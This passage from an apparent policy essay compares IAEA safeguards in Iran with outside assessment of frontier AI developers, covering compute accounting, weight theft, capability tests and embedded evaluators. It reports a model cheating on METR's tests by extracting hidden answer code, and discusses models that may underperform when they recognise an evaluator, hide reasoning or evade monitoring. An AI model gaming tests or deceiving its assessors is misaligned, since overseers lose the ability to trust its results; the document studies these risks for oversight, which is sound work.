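| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared facilities, centrifuge workshops, and other places under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared facilities |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | Some undamaged facilities, at intervals |
| March to May 2026 | Nothing |
| June to November 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant only |

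Inspectors rarely visited even Bushehr. They went there in early June 2026, but Iran then gave them no access to any facility during the period covered by the agency's next report, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They visited the plant twice more in the autumn.

### The missing uranium

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the first attacks began. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from Iran's information and past operating records. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is about 10.6 times the significant quantity of 25 kg, which is why news reports often say the uranium would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

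By mid-November 2026, the agency had been unable to check the stock for 17 months, although it aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. It also could not say where Iran's 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium gas was.

The agency still has some indirect evidence. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, it believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% is still at one site. In early 2026, it used commercial satellite images to observe vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored such uranium. The images could not show whether the vehicles were removing uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

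Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited. Iran declared the plant in 2025, but the agency cancelled its first visit when the attacks began and does not know exactly where the plant is. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has said that the plant was attacked, but the agency cannot confirm this without going there.

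### A memorandum and a referral

In June 2026, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. It provided that they would settle what to do with the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The American text (JNS, *Full text*, 2026) and the Iranian text (Sio, *FACTBOX*, 2026) have nearly the same wording on this point. Both governments would accept the agency as a supervisor despite months of war, which is one practical benefit of an assessor that belongs to neither side.

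The United States and Iran disagreed at once about what the clause meant. Vice-President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, but Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let them into the bombed facilities. Grossi said that the memorandum explicitly provided for IAEA supervision and that it was "going to happen". His reading was reasonable, since inspectors could hardly supervise the dilution of uranium they had not found and measured, but the text set no date for a visit. By mid-July, renewed fighting had wrecked the deal (Gambrell, 2026, *US, Iran ceasefire unravels*). Each side blamed the other, with the United States citing Iranian attacks on shipping.

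On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Under the Statute the board "shall" report non-compliance, but this vote came nearly 15 months after the board had found it. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto action in the council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers such action unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

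Referrals sometimes lead to enforcement. After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran did not, the council imposed several rounds of sanctions, and Russia and China voted for them. The council's power to enforce a finding depends on whether its permanent members agree at the time.

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had tried to get around the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September. But Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid, and the sanctions have not persuaded Iran to open its bombed sites.

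### Iran's charge of bias

Iran argues that the agency has taken sides. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, calls its reporting "politically influenced" and says the agency blames Iran for a situation the attackers created. He also argues that the law of treaties lets a state suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform, and says that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors because Iran was unsafe. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram of Iranian material.

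The agency replies that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances, though it accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. On the day of the first attack, Grossi reminded the board of resolutions by the agency's General Conference under which armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the agency's own Statute. But on 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

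Iran's safety argument for keeping inspectors out is strongest for the ruined plants and weaker elsewhere. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that escaped the June 2025 attacks, including three units at Bushehr, but since the war began in 2026 Iran has let inspectors into only Bushehr. It did so even after an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, so danger cannot be the only reason it keeps the others closed. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany said in November there was no technical obstacle to visiting even the damaged sites.

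Iran could also send a written report on its uranium without letting inspectors in. But the report would have to include the uranium's location, and Iran fears that its enemies would find out and bomb it. It has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to Israel and the United States. Its fears grew in November, when the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about its nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. That assurance is much less convincing to a government that expects an air strike than it might be to a factory owner worried about trade secrets.

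The argument about diversion is weaker. The board's 2025 finding concerned undeclared material and Iran's failure to explain it, so the agency did not have to prove that any declared material was missing. INFCIRC/153 also lets the board act if the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred. Without this rule, a state could avoid the consequences of diversion by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

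Iran's charge of bias is more convincing against the board than against the inspectors. The United States bombed Iran's facilities and then co-sponsored the resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. In a court, a party to the conflict could not also be one of the judges. In June 2026 the board praised the agency's work in a resolution as "professional, independent and impartial" (quoted in IAEA, 2026), but the United States had sponsored that resolution too.

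### Independent findings without access or enforcement

Grossi wrote in his report of 13 November 2026 that the agency could not rule out diversion. He did not claim that Iran had diverted anything, and he proposed "incremental steps" to bring inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. An agency controlled by Iran might have reported no diversion, and one controlled by the United States might have accused Iran of building a bomb. The agency's independence allowed it to admit that it did not know whether diversion had occurred, but did not provide the missing evidence.

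Inspectors may never recover some of that evidence. If they return and find 400 kg of the 60% uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. Iran might say the bombing had scattered it, and inspectors might be unable to tell whether this was true. If they had been able to visit regularly, they would have known how much was there just before each attack.

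The attacks have also made Iran's refusal harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is hiding a diversion, and that such a state would always refuse inspection. If an honest state would refuse only 10% of the time in peacetime, a refusal raises the observer's estimate to 71%. If an honest state would refuse 80% of the time during a war, for fear of revealing targets, a refusal raises the estimate only to 24%. An assessor that cannot get access in practice has to rely on such inferences, which are weakest in a crisis.

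Because the Security Council was divided, governments that wanted to act on the agency's findings had to act without it. The United States and Israel destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which inspectors had no power to do. But the attacks also ended inspectors' visits to Iranian facilities, which had been almost daily before June 2025 and were the best independent source of information on whether Iran still has the means to build a weapon.

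## What an assessor can and cannot measure at an AI developer

IAEA inspectors do not know where Iran's enriched uranium is, but they would know how to measure it if Iran let them in. An assessor at a frontier AI developer could have full access and still not know what to measure. The main candidates are the developer's chips and the computation they perform, the weights of its models, what those models can do, and its safety practices. None of these has all the properties that make plutonium suitable for inspection.

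| | Can an assessor count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can someone hide it? | Can a second team measure it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes, by weight | No | Yes, though work with it leaves traces | Yes |
| Chips and training compute | Chips yes; computation mostly from the developer's records | No | Yes, though large data centres are conspicuous | Chips yes; past computation only if good records survive |
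| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, easily | Yes, but this cannot rule out another copy |
| Capabilities | Only as scores on particular tests | Yes, along with the weights | Yes, if the tests are too weak | Yes, but the result depends on the test conditions |
| Safety practices | No, they call for judgement | Not relevant | Yes, if the records differ from what people do | Tests yes, past decisions no |

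### Accounting for compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why so many policy proposals start with it: large training runs need buildings that use a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the most advanced chips, and a law can specify a number of operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties.

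The developer supplies the compute figure. Ansari found that rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on self-reported compute, and that none of the three had an independent technical way to check it. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power to verify that a developer used it as described and did not secretly carry out a large training run.

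The basic sum is simple:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice. Together they deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days. If the developer secretly diverted 5% of the chips to a run of the same size, those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months.

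That is a long time to keep a training run secret, and the model might be out of date by the end. But a smaller run would be much easier to hide. The same 5,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

Small errors in the accounts matter too, as they do with material unaccounted for at a large reprocessing plant. Running all year, the 100,000 chips could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. If the accounts were accurate only to within 1%, the developer could leave out about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP unnoticed, which is more than the EU's threshold. Real accounts would also have to allow for chips that stand idle, break down or run small experiments.

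Inspectors who arrive late can still weigh plutonium. A computation that finished last month survives only in records and in whatever model it produced.

### How far outsiders can check the accounts

Some evidence of computing already exists outside the developer's control. Cloud companies record which chips a customer used and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they do not cover chips that a developer owns, and a customer can spread its work over several cloud companies. One analysis he cites uses as an example BLOOM, a model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the run by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

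Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is working, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Software that looks at both power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari found no systematic test of how it performs against deliberate disguise. Inspectors could also visit a data centre and count the chips, which needs a lot of staff but no new technology.

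Proof of training is the method closest to an IAEA inspector reweighing a can of nuclear material. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An assessor picks a stretch between two copies, repeats that part of the training, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. In the IAEA's terms, this would test whether the developer's declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because the developer could have carried out an undeclared run on other chips. The method needs more research before anyone could rely on it.

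Meters built into the chips would help with completeness. Some chips already contain counters for finding faults, but anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He thinks they need only be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's seals. Even a government could not afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, though it might insert a hidden weakness in all of them at the factory.

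Some critics doubt that governments can control compute at all. Mueller argues that AI training is just one kind of distributed computing, so regulating it would require controlling computing in general, and Ansari takes this argument seriously. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models, which developers still train in large data centres. If it can, training may become much harder to detect.

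### No significant quantity of compute

The bigger problem, which even perfect compute accounts would not solve, is that nobody has established an amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The IAEA can treat 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity because the physics of a bomb is the same everywhere and does not change from year to year. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a legal presumption, and some researchers already want to raise it to 10^26.

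One reason is that algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year (an invented rate). After two years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take a quarter of that. The 5,000 diverted chips could then train it in less than five months, although the accounts would look no worse than before.

Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run. Ansari cites work showing that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The developer could train the larger model above the threshold, never release it, and sell the smaller one, which stays below. A model may also perform better if it uses more computation when it answers, which does not count as training.

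Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also bring in many harmless academic and business projects. Compute accounts seem more useful for finding models than for judging them. An assessor cannot test a model it does not know about, and a large block of unexplained computing is a good reason to ask whether such a model exists. The IAEA similarly uses satellite images to decide where to send inspectors.

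### Weights are easy to identify and easy to copy

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. They are easier to check than plutonium in one respect, because there is no measurement error. A computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the weights, and the fingerprint will almost certainly change if even one number does. An assessor can compare fingerprints to confirm that customers are using the model it tested, as long as it can see the fingerprint calculated on the machines that serve those customers.

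But weights are also very easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying weights doesn't reduce what remains, so comparing what is there with what should be there would not reveal the theft.

This makes it harder to recover from a gap in surveillance. If a seal breaks on a can of plutonium, inspectors can measure the contents again. When the log of who has accessed a model's weights is missing an hour, an assessor who checks the weights can confirm only that the original is still there, not whether anyone copied it. The assessor can examine how well the company protects its weights, but cannot then use a count to check whether the protection worked.

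Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the filters and monitoring applied to the public version. Openly released weights raise a similar problem, because the developer cannot recall or fix copies that people have downloaded.

### Capability tests can show presence but not absence

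Assessors ultimately want to know what a model can do. In a capability evaluation, they give the model a task, such as breaking into a test computer, and record whether it succeeds. Success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats this limitation as one of the main obstacles to an IAEA for AI.

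If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, an assessor can be about 95% confident that its chance of success is below 1% per attempt. Even a 1% chance may be too high, because an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The larger problem is that the result applies only to attempts of the same kind. Inspectors who check 88 of 200 cans choose them at random from a complete list. Nobody has a list of all the instructions, software and extra training that people might one day use with a model, so an assessor cannot sample them at random. A better-equipped attacker might succeed on the first try where the assessor failed 300 times.

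### One model, three estimates

The American non-profit METR tries to put capabilities on a common scale by asking how long a task the model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

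Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, and β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

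| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | METR considers the figure outside its reliable range |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might also have solved honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had few long tasks to begin with, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged January collection would take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

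METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's post before publication. Nuclear inspectors who distrust a plant's scale can use their own, but METR's own test had stopped giving reliable measurements when METR needed them.

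### One model, two scores

The harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

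With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserving the model's internal reasoning between steps and condensing long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning ARC Prize let the model do. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-specific harness, well above its best score in the standard one. The best run in the OpenAI-specific harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

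According to ARC Prize, the standard-harness score allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other score shows how well a model performs with its maker's own tools. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

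The higher score is usually more relevant to an assessor looking for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would use whatever tools worked best. The developer normally knows most about those tools, so an assessor who wants to find a model's limits may need the developer's help. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its software for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous task could leave out a useful setting, and the assessor might never know.

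The wording of a question can change the result of an assessment. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 17 text models would identify themselves as AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%.

### Who seems to be asking

Unlike the weight of plutonium, an AI model's responses can depend on who seems to be using it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment on this with Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory. They gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, each with a name, an email address and a short professional background. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

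With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had said. It was also 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. These averages are small, but the effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

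The researchers then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from several companies. Twenty-two of the models reported lower confidence under her identity, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Some models, such as GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mentioned the user in more than 60% of their reasoning records. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, so an assessor who read their reasoning would probably not notice the effect.

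None of this would be enough to make a dangerous model look safe, and Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in the situations they tested. They worry that a future model might deliberately do worse on a test if it recognised the evaluator. An assessor can reduce this risk by using ordinary names and addresses, much as the IAEA sends samples to laboratories under code numbers. But if every test uses invented names, assessors will miss anything a model does only with particular real people.

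Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently during the test. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that assessors need to sample what a model does when it has not detected that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that this would not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right. Samples from ordinary use can show whether a model behaves as it did in the tests, but someone still has to test for dangers that have not yet appeared in ordinary use.

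### Must the assessor be as able as the model?

Rost thinks the difference between nuclear and AI assessment is more fundamental than test conditions. He argues that nuclear inspectors do not have to be as capable as the people they inspect, because physical measurements do not depend on how capable the inspected party is. In his view, assessing an AI model's capabilities does require an assessor as capable as the model, so it will become impossible once models are more capable than the people judging them.

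His point about nuclear inspectors is mostly right, though easy to overstate. Inspectors need considerable expertise, even if they do not need to match the best scientists in the country they inspect. An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. But someone had to recognise the parts on the Iraqi trucks as calutrons, and Iran would have gained little by barring enrichment experts if any trained technician could have replaced them.

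His claim about AI is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If a model breaks into a test computer and retrieves a secret file, an assessor who could not have done so can still confirm that the file is genuine. ARC Prize could score GPT-6 Astra even though the model needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. In cases like these, an assessor can show that a model has a capability the assessor lacks.

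Rost's argument is much more convincing where the answer is hard to check. An assessor who reads a model's research plan, or its argument that a design is safe, has to understand the subject well enough to spot a clever mistake. Someone also has to invent tasks hard enough to reveal the model's limits. The assessor has to notice cheating, too. If METR had missed every exploit in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have estimated a time horizon of more than 270 hours instead of 11.3.

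Assessors can use other AI models, as Zhong and colleagues did to search thousands of reasoning records. This lets a small team check more, but somebody then has to find out whether the assisting model is reliable, and it may have the same blind spots as the model being assessed.

Chiodo gives similar-sounding advice, that an audit team should include every role on the development team, but this compares the auditors with the company's staff. A government or auditing firm could in principle hire enough people to follow it, but hiring would not be enough if Rost is right about the models themselves.

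Rost rated six existing systems of oversight on his own and presents the patterns he found as hypotheses. In his sample, the most capable AI systems also had some of the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the problems. He also accepts that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works. An assessor's limited ability is therefore a greater obstacle to judging a model than to stopping one.

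### Checking safety practices

An assessor can learn a lot about a developer without measuring its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, using release checklists, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. If a company's rules require a safety team to approve the test results before a model is released, an auditor can compare the dates of the tests, the approval and the release, then ask the people involved what happened. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's accounts with its operating logs.

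Auditors can also repeat some of the company's own evaluations to check whether it ran them as described and reported them fairly. But they may not be able to tell whether managers pressured a safety team to approve a release, because the record may show only the approval. A company may also follow its rules perfectly when the rules themselves are bad, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether they are.

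Assessing the whole company also prevents an assessor from examining only its safest product. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than anything the public can use. An accurate audit of the main product could therefore miss the greatest risk.

Even an accurate finding can soon be out of date. The company might loosen a filter or give the model access to a new tool without changing the weights. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also want automatic monitoring of the parts that change quickly. Such monitoring would give auditors something like the continuity of knowledge that the IAEA gets from its seals and cameras.

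### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ widely in what they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a developer's precautions are poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
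|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of one system, some internal information | They found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
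| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous oversight; all models, and any area of concern | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating; unannounced inspections, physical tests of chips | The company has kept to an agreed limit on compute, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Entirely new methods of evasion, chips compromised before delivery |

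Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. At AAL-1 they mostly take the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 they rely on direct evidence, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that what they sampled is typical of the rest. IAEA inspectors cannot assume that a state is not deceiving them, so AAL-4 is the level closest in spirit to safeguards.

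METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks most like AAL-1, although METR did not label it that way. METR had access to the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents of the model misbehaving. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. If a later model misbehaved much less often, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

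Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they stressed the uncertainty. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic because that level depends partly on hardware that can prove what it has computed. By the estimates Ansari cites, secure meters on chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and install widely. AAL-3 also depends on compute accounts, and its conclusion about undisclosed training runs would be much more useful if auditors stated the margin of error, as the IAEA does for material unaccounted for.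 In the example of the 100,000 chips, auditors whose accounts had a 1% margin of error could not rule out a secret run at the EU's threshold.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 mainly deal with the possibility that the company is hiding something. They do less about capabilities that nobody, including the developer, has found yet. OpenAI's own staff were puzzled when they first saw GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score tripled after they changed two settings in the harness.

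## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies

OpenAI's staff could find the settings that were holding the model back because they knew their own software. An outside assessor might never have found them. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer partly to learn such things from its people and systems. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's models and the company's own.

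Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called for slower AI development. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, with "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such access should let evaluators follow a model through training, see how the company decides to build and release it, and talk to employees directly.

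The companies then had to negotiate terms with the evaluators. Both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The fear is reasonable, but details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and the best evidence of the model's risks, so any rule that fully protects the secrets will also hide some of the evidence.

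### What evaluators could do before the pledges

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that, under its earlier terms, assessors signed confidentiality agreements and the company reviewed and approved their publications to protect secrets and check facts. In OpenAI's sample contract clauses, confidential information included the terms of the contract and anything an assessor produced with a model not yet released. An assessor who signed these clauses therefore needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it was under.

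In a forum post called *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR once described its work with AI companies as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements for access. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low and judged Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable.

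An earlier version of that review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. Correcting mistakes before publication is useful, but readers who see only the final text may think the company's first attempt was better than it was. METR avoided this by giving both counts in a footnote.

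### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October 2026. It is developing three tiers of access, which CNA describes as follows:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
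- Evaluators in the third tier have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have refused to let SecureBio publish an unfavourable one.

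Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network).

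Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. This could matter for safety if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Evaluators who relied on reading that reasoning would need to know. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but Anthropic decides whether they do.

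Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly call a redaction excessive as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. METR also said its report would describe the scope and limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

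Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers access, staff interviews, publication, disputes and conflicts of interest, but the terms differ from one assessor to another, and so does the work:

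- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can test copies of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether anyone would notice.
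- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other firms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer fix its models is valuable, but it is not third-party assessment in the sense used here.

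METR has more freedom than the other three to decide what to look for, at least within its chosen training run. It sets its own priorities and can design new tests as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

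### Who may talk to whom

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom the evaluators may speak to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

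Under a second rule, which Apollo described when it announced the pilot, evaluators can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it by other means. The agreement calls this formal confirmation "attestation". If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

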